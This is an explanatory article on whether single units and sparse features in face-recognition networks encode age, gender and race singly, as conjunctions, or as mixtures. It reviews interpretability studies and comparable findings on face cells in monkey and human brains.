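# How units in face-recognition networks encode age, gender and race together, and how to test a compound label

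## How a face-recognition network represents a face, and what a label for one unit claims

A face-recognition network is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that software can decide whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use these networks to recognise their owners, and police use them to look for suspects. Developers train them using only the identity of the person in each picture, but the lists of numbers also carry information about age, gender and race. Researchers who look inside these networks sometimes give a single internal component a label such as "young male Asians". They disagree about whether one component can encode such a combination, only one of its parts, or a mixture that no short phrase fits.

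### From photograph to decision

At an automatic passport gate, for example, software finds the traveller's face in the camera picture and locates five points on it (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). It then shifts, rotates and scales the picture until those points sit in standard places, and crops it to 112 by 112 pixels. The network converts this crop into a template, a list of 512 numbers in most of the networks discussed here and 128 in the older FaceNet.

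The gate then compares the fresh template p with the template q from the passport photograph. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖),

which treats the two lists as arrows in a 512-dimensional space and depends only on the angle between them. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, report averages of about 0.5 for two photographs of one person and 0.08 for photographs of two different people, with enough spread around both figures that the two groups overlap.

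The system accepts the traveller if the similarity reaches a threshold. *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues), which describes a software library for looking inside such networks, gives thresholds of 0.25 for the network AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace. With a lower threshold, the system accepts more impostors (false matches), and with a higher one it rejects more rightful travellers (false non-matches). In *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems*, Groß, Heindorf and Terhörst (2025) tested a conventional system with the false match rate fixed at one in a thousand. It failed to match 2.6 per cent of genuine pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of web photographs, and 3.9 per cent in a more difficult collection. The system does not use the traveller's age, gender or race at any step.

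### Why attributes survive training on identity

During training, developers attach an extra layer to the network that holds one vector for each person in the training set. For every training photograph, the software measures the angle between the template and each vector, then adjusts the network so that the angle to the right person's vector shrinks relative to the others. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) adds a fixed margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the right person's angle before scoring, so a template counts as correct only if it is closer to that person's vector than to any other by at least that much. This groups one person's photographs together and pushes different people's photographs apart. During training, the angle to the right person's vector falls from around 90 degrees to around 30. The developers then discard the extra layer and keep the part of the network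 that makes templates.

*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) varies the margin with the quality of the photograph. Some training pictures are so degraded that nobody could identify the person, and a network trained on them learns clothing colour or image resolution instead. The method therefore emphasises hard examples when the picture is good and easy ones when it is bad. It estimates quality from the length of the template before normalisation, which correlated at 0.52 with a standard image-quality score.

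Both methods use only names as labels. The networks still encode gender because it helps tell people apart. A man and a woman are almost never the same person, so placing male and female faces in different regions separates a large share of the pairs a network has to separate. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, tested this idea on 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For each attribute, they measured how much it varies between photographs of one person and how strongly it shifts the distances between templates of different people. Across five networks, the rank correlation between the two measures lay between −0.57 and −0.66, so attributes that vary less within a person tend to shape the space more. Being male hardly varies between photographs of one person, while smiling often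 does, and male and female faces form visibly separate regions. This separation is only a tendency, since no attribute split the templates into distinct clusters the way identity does.

The same logic should apply to race, but CelebA has no race labels, so the correlation does not test this. Age fits the explanation less well. When Leroy and colleagues varied eight properties of synthetic faces, age and head angle were among those to which all three networks they tested were most sensitive, even though a network that has to match photographs of one person at 25 and at 45 would seem to do best by ignoring age. Leroy and colleagues suggest that a network that ignored age could not rely on simpler cues to identity, such as hair colour or the exact proportions of the face.

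Estimates of how much information survives vary between studies and with the networks and photographs tested. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from templates alone and found up to 74 of them predictable. With ArcFace templates of CelebA faces, it scored 98.4 per cent for "male" and 83.6 per cent for "young", where guessing would score 50. The ArcFace score for race was much lower, at 66.2 per cent for "Asian" on LFW, against 95.5 per cent with FaceNet templates. Terhörst and colleagues attributed ArcFace's weak results on LFW partly to a shortage of training data after they removed doubtful labels. ArcFace's score for "male" also fell on LFW, to 83.9 per cent, which supports this explanation. In any case, a classifier's failure to predict an attribute does not show that the template lacks the information.

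Rubab and colleagues fitted their method without attribute labels. They computed one linear map from face templates into the space of CLIP, a general model that relates pictures to text, and then searched the mapped templates with nine phrases about age, gender and ethnicity. On a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, ArcFace templates scored 0.73, CLIP's own representations of the photographs scored 0.77, and a random map scored 0.29. The 0.73 is an average over the nine phrases, but it would be hard to reach if the templates contained no information about ethnicity.

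### Units and sparse features

All of these results concern the whole template. A classifier that uses 512 numbers together can recover gender even if no single number tracks it. A unit is one coordinate of any layer in the network, such as one of those 512 numbers; many papers call it a neuron. Its activation is the value it takes for a given image. The simplest way to guess what a unit encodes is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the maximally and minimally activating examples.

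A single label rarely fits a template unit cleanly. Rot and colleagues found that each unit was active on about half of the photographs in Glint360K, a collection of about 17 million faces. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so each unit takes part in many features. For example, two units can hold three features if the features point 120 degrees apart in the plane. The features then interfere with one another a little, but this does little harm as long as few of them are present in any one face. A 512-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

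A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is meant to undo this packing. Analysts train it on finished templates and leave the face-recognition network as it is. Its encoder expands a template x into a much longer list,

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the template as a weighted sum,

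x̂ = D f(x) + c,

in which c is a constant and each column of D is a direction in template space that belongs to one entry of the long list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, with strength λ, which grows with every activation and so keeps most entries at zero for any given face.

An entry in the long list is called a sparse feature. Papers also call it a latent or a sparse neuron, so it is easy to confuse with a unit of the original network. The lists that Rot and colleagues trained have 65,536 entries, 128 for each number in the template. The active entries are sparse relative to the length of the list. In their four autoencoders for AdaFace, a template switched on between 342 and 941 entries on average, depending on the autoencoder, and the larger figure exceeds the 512 numbers in the template itself.

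The sparsity penalty also makes the surviving activations too small. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries; Rot and colleagues chose k = 400 for AdaFace. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets entries below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active entries across each batch of faces during training, so some faces can use more entries than others.

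When faces are ranked by how strongly they activate a template unit, the bottom of the ranking identifies particular faces. But a sparse feature is zero for nearly every face, so its minimally activating examples are an arbitrary selection from the many faces tied at zero.

### What the words in a label refer to

"Race", "gender" and "age" here mean categories that annotators or classifiers assigned to photographs, regardless of how the people in them would describe themselves. Rot and colleagues checked some of their labels with DeepFace, an open-source package that has six race categories (Asian, Indian, Black, White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic) and two gender categories. For age they used FairFace, a classifier that sorts faces into nine bands: 0–2, 3–9, each decade from 10–19 to 60–69, and 70 or over.

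These schemes differ from one another and from ordinary speech. DeepFace's "Asian" label excludes Indian faces. CelebA has a single yes-or-no label for "young", while LFW has separate labels for baby, child, youth, middle aged and senior. A classifier produced the LFW labels, and Terhörst and colleagues discarded about half of them as too uncertain to use.

### Three readings of "young male Asians"

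Rot and colleagues gave this label to one sparse feature of AdaFace, but at least three kinds of feature could have led to it. The feature may respond to one attribute, say Asian faces, and the label may include the other two words only because most of the Asian faces in the collection happen to belong to young men. It may be a conjunction, which responds only when all three attributes are present. Or it may be an additive mixture, in which each attribute adds its own amount regardless of the others. The activations below are invented. In the last column, an Asian face adds 0.5, a male face 0.3 and a young face 0.2.

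| Face | One attribute (Asian) | Conjunction | Additive mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Asian man | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Old Asian man | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Young Asian woman | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Young white man | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

No face outranks the young Asian man under any of the readings, so we have to use the ranks of the other three faces to tell the readings apart. Each of the three is a near miss, an image that fits every part of the label except one.

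A sparse feature's encoder can turn an additive response into a conjunctive one. Suppose the additive column gives the feature's entry in Wx, and the feature's offset in b is −0.85. After the ReLU, the young Asian man has an activation of 0.15 and the other three faces have zero, which is the pattern of a conjunction. Statisticians use the term "interaction" for the part of a response that the sum of the separate effects does not explain. Here the input to the ReLU has no interaction, but the sparse feature has a strong one, so "young male Asians" could be a fair description of the feature while being misleading about the network.

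A compound label also makes several claims, each of which can be false on its own. Two of them are that the images that activate the feature fit the label (precision) and that the images that fit the label activate the feature (recall). A feature that responded only to young Asian men with moustaches would have high precision but low recall, while one that responded to every man would have high recall but low precision. Todorov and colleagues check for both kinds of failure. They first rank features by selectivity, which is the share of images with a given concept that activate the feature minus the share of images without the concept that activate it. A high score does not show that the concept describes the feature, so they then take the images that activate the feature most strongly and count how many a classifier or a vision-language model assigns to the concept.

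The label also claims that each of its words is needed, which can be false even when both other claims hold across a whole dataset. If nearly every Asian face in a dataset belonged to a young man, a feature for Asian faces would fit the label "young male Asians" as well as it fit "Asians". Real datasets have similar correlations. Terhörst and colleagues found that the CelebA faces annotators had marked as attractive mostly belonged to young women, usually with makeup and accessories. A feature that responded only to lipstick could therefore have top images that a viewer would caption "attractive young women". Testing whether "male" belongs in "young male Asians" requires checking how the feature responds to young Asian women.

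## The view that a unit encodes one attribute

The simplest view is that a unit encodes a single attribute, even if the images that activate it most all show young Asian men. Support for this view comes mainly from 2014–2022 work on face-recognition networks that did not use the angular margins of ArcFace and AdaFace.

Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) were early to argue for this view, in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*. They trained a network called DeepID2+ on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people, then tested the units of its top hidden layer one at a time on LFW, using people who were not in the training data. For some attributes, the best single unit distinguished faces with the attribute from faces without it with about 97 per cent accuracy. They gave the two classes equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Some units were nearly always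 active when a given attribute was present and others were nearly always inactive, and both kinds predicted the attribute well.

### Predicting an attribute from one output

In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to recognise the people in the VGGFace2 collection. They repeated the training six times from different random starts, then tried to predict each of CelebA's 40 attributes from the outputs of each layer. For each attribute, they used 2,048 photographs to train the predictor and 6,144 to validate it, and half of the photographs had the attribute.

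A hidden layer can have more than 800,000 outputs, each the response of one filter at one place in the picture, so testing every output separately would take too long. Diniz and Schwartz narrowed the field with partial least squares. This method finds the weighted sum of a layer's outputs that varies most closely with the attribute label, removes what that sum explains, and repeats until it has eight sums. Each output j then gets a score for its share in them,

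VIP(j) = √( m Σᵢ SSᵢ (wᵢⱼ / ‖wᵢ‖)² / Σᵢ SSᵢ ),

where m is the number of outputs in the layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight of output j in the i-th sum, and SSᵢ is the amount of variation that sum explains. The squared scores average 1, so an output that scores 3 contributes nine times as much as the average one. High scores are rare.

Diniz and Schwartz kept the eight highest-scoring outputs of each layer as candidates and trained a simple classifier on each one alone. They picked the best on the validation photographs and measured it on CelebA's test set. Diniz's 2021 master's thesis, *Representação de Atributos Faciais nas Camadas, Canais e Neurônios de Redes Neurais*, extended the experiment to two more networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last column is for a ResNet-50 that Diniz and Schwartz trained on the attributes themselves.

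| Attribute | One unit, ResNet-50 | One unit, MobileNetV2 | One unit, VGG16 | Best whole layer, ResNet-50 | Trained on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 96.2 | 97.3 | 89.9 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 96.1 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Wearing hat | 96.3 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Young | 72.4 | 80.4 | 66.8 | 83.4 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 83.1 | 90.2 |

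One ResNet-50 unit scores within two points of a network built to classify gender, which is hard to explain if the information about gender is spread evenly over thousands of units. A single unit does much worse on age.

The significance of each accuracy figure depends on the attribute's base rate. Diniz left the test set in its natural proportions, so a rule that always gives the more common answer scores that answer's share of the set. This hardly matters for "male", because a constant answer could reach 96 per cent only if nearly everyone in CelebA were of one gender. It matters more for hats and eyeglasses, which most people in photographs don't wear. If 5 per cent of faces wore a hat, always answering "no hat" would score 95 per cent, barely below the unit's 96.3. The unit is still better than that rule, because its classifier was fitted to balanced samples, where a constant answer scores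 50 per cent. But if it were right about 96.3 per cent of hatted and of bare heads alike, then among 1,000 faces it would find 48 of the 50 hats and also label 35 bare heads as hatted, so the label "hat" would have high recall but a precision of only 58 per cent. The ResNet-50 unit for "young" would do worse than a constant answer if more than 72.4 per cent of the test faces carried that label, which is quite possible in a collection of celebrities.

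In the middle layers, eight units predicted most attributes about as well as the whole layer did, but in the last layers eight units did much worse than the whole layer. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that units in the last layers begin to specialise in identity, which would spread the attribute information among them. Since the template comes from the end of the network, their results support single-attribute units inside the network better than single-attribute coordinates in the template. The older DeepID2+ result is better evidence for the end of the network.

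The network also does not seem to depend on its best units. Diniz set the highest-scoring 10 per cent of a layer's outputs to zero, far more than the eight candidates, and accuracy from whole later layers fell by only 3 or 4 points. The many weak units that remained must have held most of the same information. So even a unit that predicts gender almost perfectly may be only one of many places where the network represents gender.

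### Matching units to a dictionary of faces

Diniz and Schwartz start with an attribute and look for a unit. In *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2022) instead take each unit in a layer and look for concepts that fit it. Their concepts come from a Face Dictionary, a set of labelled photographs drawn from three public collections. Twelve concepts are global, meaning they describe the whole face: four age bands, two genders, four ethnicities (White, Black, Asian and Indian) and two skin tones. Another 38 are local, meaning they are tied to a region of the face, and include parts such as the nose, attributes such as eyeglasses, and action units, which are standard codes for movements of particular facial muscles.

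The procedure, called Hierarchical Network Dissection, has three stages. The first handles global concepts. For each dictionary image n, it records the unit's highest activation anywhere in the picture, Mₙ, and ranks the images from weakest (Rₙ = 1) to strongest. Each category s, such as "female", then gets the score

CSₛ = (1/Nₛ) Σₙ Rₙ Mₙ,

where the sum runs over the Nₛ images in that category. Dividing by the total for all categories of the same kind turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A unit gets an age or ethnicity label if the share exceeds 0.30, where an indifferent unit would have 0.25, and a gender or skin-tone label if it exceeds 0.55, where an indifferent unit would have 0.50. These are very low bars. Teotia and colleagues set them there because the shares of different categories hardly ever lie far apart, so a unit labelled "male" may respond to women nearly as strongly.

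The second stage finds where on the face the unit responds. It compares the area of strongest activation with a mask for each local concept and computes their overlap. This is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. The concept with the highest overlap determines the region, for example the cheeks. The third stage gives each concept in that region a score like the one above, multiplied by its overlap. The unit receives every label whose share exceeds 1.5 times the average for the region.

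Network Dissection, the older method on which this one builds, labels each unit only with the concept that has the best overlap, which can hide other concepts the unit responds to. In a gender classifier, unit 142 had its best overlap with "5 o'clock shadow" (0.19, against 0.11 for "rosy cheeks"), but "rosy cheeks" had the larger share in the third stage (0.23 against 0.19). Network Dissection would have labelled the unit a stubble detector, although it responded at least as well to rosy cheeks, which Teotia and colleagues associate mostly with women.

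They dissected six networks, two of them trained for face recognition:

- In FaceNet, trained on millions of photographs, units matched most of the local concepts, and many leaned towards particular categories of age, gender, ethnicity and skin tone.
- A ResNet-50 trained for recognition on FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 images, matched far fewer concepts, mostly ones that cover a large area of the face. It was also a weaker recogniser, with 86.8 per cent accuracy on its own validation set, where FaceNet reached 99.6 per cent on LFW.
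- Most labelled units in an age estimator leaned towards an age band, and those in a gender classifier divided evenly between male and female.
- A network that rated beauty had many units for muscle movements and for skin tone.
- Most units in a smile classifier leaned towards one gender. Teotia and colleagues went back to the training photographs and found that 60 per cent of the smiling faces were female.

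In most of the networks, roughly 70 to 80 per cent of units in the deeper layers received at least one label, compared with 50 to 60 per cent under Network Dissection, which has no global concepts. In the beauty and FairFace networks, few layers reached 50 per cent. High coverage is weak evidence that each unit encodes one attribute, because the threshold for a global label is close to chance.

A controlled experiment gives some reason to trust the labels. Teotia and colleagues trained gender classifiers on sets of photographs in which the percentage of men wearing eyeglasses and the percentage of women wearing them added up to 100. When all the men and none of the women wore eyeglasses, the classifier had more than three times as many units labelled "eyeglasses" as when half of each group did. But the intermediate mixtures produced about as many as the even split. Counting the units with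 a given label can therefore reveal an extreme bias in the training data but miss a moderate one, although units for the eye region as a whole became more common as the bias grew.

### Face cells in macaques

Some of the most striking evidence for single-attribute coding comes from animals. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used recordings from 159 cells in a face-selective area of the brains of two macaques, which had looked at 2,100 photographs of human faces. They compared the cells with the units of a β-VAE, a network that squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers z and rebuilds the picture from it. Training maximises

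E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards rebuilding the picture x accurately. The second penalises the list for differing from a simple distribution whose entries are independent. A larger β increases the penalty and tends to push each number towards encoding one factor of variation, such as age, hairstyle or gender, without using labels in training.

Higgins and colleagues compared the two systems by predicting each cell's firing from all the units of a model, using a regression that keeps as few weights as possible. A cell aligns well with the model if one unit accounts for most of the prediction. The β-VAEs aligned with the cells about as well as small random groups of the cells did with the whole population. Alignment dropped sharply when Higgins and colleagues blended the recordings into artificial cells, each a random weighted average of the real ones. Blending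 keeps much of the information but changes how it is divided among the cells, so it should have made little difference if the real cells were already arbitrary mixtures. One cell's firing tracked the β-VAE's unit for gender, and another's tracked its unit for smiling. Twelve cells, each matched to one unit, were enough to rebuild recognisable versions of faces that were not in the network's training data.

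The match is imperfect. When 300 people chose a name for each of 11 β-VAE units from 17 options, on average only 32.1 per cent agreed on the same name, compared with 11.8 per cent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9 per cent for the least clear unit to 70.5 per cent for the clearest. Only about a tenth of the cells had a single β-VAE unit that explained more than half of the variation that the best rival model explained with all 50 of its units.

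The comparison is more a reason for caution than evidence that units in face-recognition networks encode one attribute each. Higgins and colleagues also tested VGG-Face, which had learned to tell 2,622 people apart, and a classifier that shared the β-VAE's encoder but learned identities instead. Both aligned with the cells less well than the β-VAE did. The β-VAE's training objective includes a term that encourages one-factor units, and training on identity has no such term. Later work has continued to use disentangling models. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) related one to human brain scans and found that raters could interpret most of its dimensions. But a brain scan pools the activity of many cells, so it cannot show what a single cell encodes.

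### Predicting an attribute and encoding only that attribute

A unit in a recognition network that predicts gender with high accuracy may still respond to age or race. The table gives the mean activations of three invented units for four groups of equal size. Each face's activation is close to its group's mean.

| Group | Gender only | Gender plus age | Age matters only among men |
|---|---|---|---|
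| Young men | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Old men | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Young women | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Old women | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In every column, men average 0.8 and women 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 sorts all the faces correctly by gender. The test that Diniz and Schwartz used would give all three units a perfect score for "male", even though the unit in the last column responds far more to young men than to old men. High accuracy for gender shows that age rarely moves a response to the wrong side of the threshold, but age can still change the response a lot on either side. The same is true of race, so a unit that responded much more to white men than to Black men could have passed as a unit for "male".

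Hierarchical Network Dissection does a little better, because it allows several labels per unit. Applying the first-stage formula to one photograph from each group gives the three units shares of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.91 for "male", and 0.50, 0.66 and 0.67 for "young". With a threshold of 0.55, the gender-only unit gets the label "male", while the other two get "male" and "young". The method thus detects that age matters, but its labels don't distinguish the additive mixture from the unit with a strong interaction. It cannot label either unit "young men", because the Face Dictionary doesn't include that combination. If a dictionary contains only single attributes, finding mostly single attributes is therefore poor evidence against compound labels. Later methods add logical combinations to the list of candidates.

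A unit may also respond to a simpler feature that correlates with the attribute in its label. Diniz noticed that even the earliest layers predicted gender well, which is odd for such a high-level category, and suggested that the classifier might be using eyebrow thickness or facial hair. In those layers, a network with random weights predicted the 40 attributes about as well, on average, as one trained on faces. A unit that responds to thick eyebrows could score highly for "male" and respond just as strongly to women with thick eyebrows.

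If a unit encodes only gender, its activation should stay about the same across people of the same gender, whatever their age, race or identity. There is evidence against this, at least for identity. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde et al., 2020) reports that identity had a much larger effect than gender on the units of a 512-number template. If a unit encoded only gender, identity would have no effect beyond that of gender.

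## The view that a unit carries a mixture of attributes that no label fits

If identity affects a unit much more than gender does, the label "male" leaves out most of what changes the unit's response, and a longer label such as "young male Asians" may too. Some researchers conclude that each number in a template mixes many kinds of information about a face, so no short phrase can describe it. Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) made the fullest case for this view in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, the journal version of the preprint that reported the large effect of identity.

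### Recognising people from a few units

Parde and colleagues used a 101-layer network trained on about 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They tested it on 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people from IJB-C, a public benchmark. They tried to recognise people using only a random subset of the template's 512 units. They started with all 512 and halved the number until two were left, making 50 random picks at each size.

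To measure recognition, they compared each of 5,562 photographs with each of another 5,562, which gave about 31 million pairs. They scored the results with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random pair showing the same person has a higher similarity than a random pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Units kept | Share of the template | Area under the ROC curve |
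|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 3% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.72 |

The figure for 16 units comes from the preprint *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*. An area under the ROC curve of 0.95 means that a genuine pair scores below a random impostor pair one time in twenty, which is too often for a passport gate. But 16 units still do remarkably well given that nobody selected them for the task, and it made little difference which 16 were used.

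The units mostly hold different pieces of the useful information rather than all repeating the same information. Parde and colleagues found this by correlating the activations of every pair of units across the photographs; 95 per cent of the correlations were between −0.17 and 0.17.

### How weakly a single unit predicts gender

With all 512 units, a linear classifier identified gender correctly in 91.1 per cent of photographs, and a linear regression predicted viewpoint (how far the head is turned from the camera) to within 7.35 degrees. Gender accuracy fell steadily as Parde and colleagues removed units. Viewpoint predictions worsened much faster and were no better than chance with 32 units, which were still enough to recognise people very well.

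They also measured how much of the variance in each unit's activation each attribute explained on its own.

| Attribute | Average share of variance | Range across the 512 units | Units with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | 65.7% to 76.1% | all |
| Gender | 0.45% | about 0 to 4.1% | 71.5% |
| Viewpoint | 0.20% | about 0 to 1.8% | 54.7% |

So most units carry some information about gender, but very little. Suppose a unit's activations follow bell curves of equal width for men and women. For the best unit in the template, with 4.1 per cent of its variance due to gender, the two averages would be about 0.42 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would sort 58 per cent of a balanced set of faces correctly. For the average unit, the figure would be 53 per cent. Both are far below the 96 or 97 per cent that single units reached in the work on hidden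 layers.

The same arithmetic shows how the whole template can still predict gender well. If the units are uncorrelated and dᵢ is the distance between the male and female averages of unit i, in standard deviations, then the best weighted sum of all the units separates the averages by D, where

D² = Σᵢ dᵢ² ≈ 512 × 0.018 ≈ 9.4.

D is then about 3.1, enough to classify 94 per cent of a balanced set correctly. That is close to the 91.1 per cent that Parde and colleagues measured, so hundreds of units that are each barely better than chance can account for the result without a gender unit in the template.

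With 3,531 people and only about six photographs of each, even random numbers would give identity a share of about 16 per cent, though the measured 69 per cent is still far above that. A bigger problem is that the identity share includes everything that stays the same across one person's photographs, including gender, race and much of the variation in age. Parde and colleagues did not test race or age. A unit that mainly separated Asian faces from white ones would have a large identity effect and a small gender effect, just like the units they found. Their results therefore rule out a unit for "male" in this template, but not one for "Asian".

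### Directions for identity, gender and viewpoint

Information spread thinly over the units can still be concentrated along other directions in the 512-dimensional space. Parde and colleagues looked for such directions using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the templates vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on up to 512 components. Each component is a weighted sum of all the units.

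Unlike the units, the components differed greatly in which attributes they carried. Identity had its largest effects on the first components. The effects of gender peaked twice, at roughly components 2 to 10 and 164 to 202, and those of viewpoint peaked between about 220 and 230. Parde and colleagues then tried to predict each attribute from sets of 30 neighbouring components, first 1–30, then 2–31, and so on. Each attribute was easiest to predict from the sets where its effects were largest.

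They also computed a direction for each attribute and compared it with the components:

- For identity, they averaged all the templates of one person, which gave one direction per person.
- The gender direction was the line along which their classifier separated men from women.
- For viewpoint, they took the list of weights from the regression that predicted the angle of the head.

The identity directions lay mostly within the first 150 components, the gender direction mostly within components 150 to 200, and the viewpoint direction mostly beyond component 200. The network therefore encodes the three kinds of information in roughly separate components, with identity in those along which the templates vary most.

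### Why the units do not line up with the attributes

In the last step, Parde and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every unit and every component. Unit 1 corresponds to the direction [1, 0, 0, …], unit 2 to [0, 1, 0, …], and so on. A unit tuned to gender should point in nearly the same direction as some of the gender components and be almost at right angles to the rest. But for all 512 units, the similarities were spread evenly over the components, and the similarities for identity, gender and viewpoint components overlapped almost completely.

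This even spread also explains why identity has such a large effect on every unit. If sₖ is a face's score on component k, measured from the average face, and cᵢₖ is the cosine between unit i and that component, then the unit's activation differs from its own average by

Σₖ cᵢₖ sₖ.

The squared cosines of one unit add up to 1, so with an even spread each cosine has a size of about 0.04, and the unit gives roughly equal weight to every component. But scores on the early components vary most from face to face, and those components carry most of the identity information. So the activation of an evenly mixed unit depends mostly on who is in the picture and only slightly on gender or viewpoint.

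Parde and colleagues argue that this is what we should expect from the way the network learns. Training rewards it for separating people, and for that purpose "any orthogonal basis is as good as any other". If a rotation R turns all the templates together, the product of two templates stays the same,

(Rp) · (Rq) = p · q,

and so do their lengths. Every cosine similarity is unchanged, and the system makes exactly the same decisions. During training, the vectors that stand for people can rotate along with the templates, so the training score doesn't change either. Out of all the possible rotations, very few would put gender on one axis and age on another, and nothing in the training objective favours them.

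Parde and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to describe these units as tuned, and they prefer to call them "identity separators". A unit's low activations help to identify people as much as its high ones do, and the template as a whole predicts both gender and viewpoint. A neurophysiologist who recorded from the units one at a time, as researchers do with brain cells, could miss both facts. Most units would respond strongly to some people and weakly to others, so they would look like units for particular people. None would look tuned to gender or viewpoint, and the neurophysiologist might wrongly conclude that the network had discarded both.

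This is a serious problem for anyone who labels a template unit from its strongest examples. Even if the top images all show young Asian men, the unit could also help separate two elderly white women whose activations both lie in the middle of its range. The label "young Asian man" would be accurate for a few images but give no information about the unit's effect on the rest.

### Cells that measure a face along an axis

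Research on monkeys led to a similar picture of single cells. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, found that the firing rate of a face cell in a macaque is proportional to the position of a face along one axis of a face space. According to Scientific American's *How We Save Face*, they described faces by 50 characteristics, such as the distance between the eyes and the tone of the skin, and generated 2,000 faces that varied in them. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the axis code as an equation,

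r = c · f + c₀,

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of features of the face, c is the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant.

A change v in the face has no effect on the cell if c · v = 0. With 50 features, 49 independent directions of change satisfy this condition, so a cell can respond identically to faces that look nothing alike. Chang and Tsao confirmed this by making such faces (also covered in Neuroscience News, *Deciphering the Enigma of How Faces are Encoded in the Brain*). One cell therefore cannot identify a face, but each cell's response gives one equation in the 50 unknown features, and with recordings from 205 cells Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen.

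An axis need not correspond to a word. Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of a cell that combines nose width with eye size along its axis and ignores changes in the lips. The cell's list of weights describes it fully. Some axes may still have a simple name, and Higgins and colleagues matched one cell to gender and another to smiling. The axis code allows both kinds of cell, so it supports the mixture view only where the weights are spread over features that no single word covers.

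A cell's axis can also change. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that the axis estimated from a cell's responses to faces was unrelated to the axis estimated from its responses to other objects. For faces, the axis at first matched the object axis, then switched about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Even a perfect label for such a cell would hold for only part of its response.

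Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, rejected the claim that the paper had "cracked the code" for recognising individual faces. They pointed out that researchers had long explained face recognition by the activity of many cells together, and that hardly anyone had seriously defended the idea of one cell per person. Parde and colleagues also hesitate to equate the axis code with their own results, because reconstructing a picture of a face is a different task from recognising the same person in photographs that vary in pose and lighting.

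### Cells that respond to a region of face space

In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of code in humans. They recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients who had electrodes implanted in the amygdala and hippocampus, two brain areas important for memory. In the main experiment, 12 patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities.

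Cao and colleagues ran the photographs through VGG-Face and mapped the faces at each layer using t-SNE, which arranges items on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. For each cell, they weighted every face on the map by how strongly the cell had fired at it, smoothed the result, and compared it with 1,000 maps made from shuffled responses. A cell passed if it fired more than expected in a patch larger than 2.5 per cent of the map.

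Of the 1,577 cells that fired often enough to analyse, 417 passed the test on at least one of six later layers. Only 7 to 11 per cent passed on any one layer, so the region code describes a minority of cells. A typical patch covered 2.5 to 11 per cent of the map, and the faces in it shared a combination of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness.

Under a region code, the response falls when a face leaves the region in any direction, whereas under an axis code it keeps rising as the face moves further along the axis and does not change when the face moves at right angles to it. An axis code adds up contributions from separate features, while a region code is closer to a conjunction, because a face has to match in several respects at once. Cao and colleagues looked for axis coding in their cells and found it in only a small proportion, which was not statistically significant.

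They conclude that the regions follow visual similarity and that race, gender and age cannot explain them. The clearest support comes from an experiment with 300 computer-generated faces, all white, in which 61 of 658 cells still responded to a region that race could not have defined. In another experiment, the patients saw photographs of 144 strangers. For 26 cells, some of these faces fell inside the region identified from the celebrity photographs, and the cells fired more for them than for the strangers' faces outside it. The difference was reliable but small (0.18 standard deviations).

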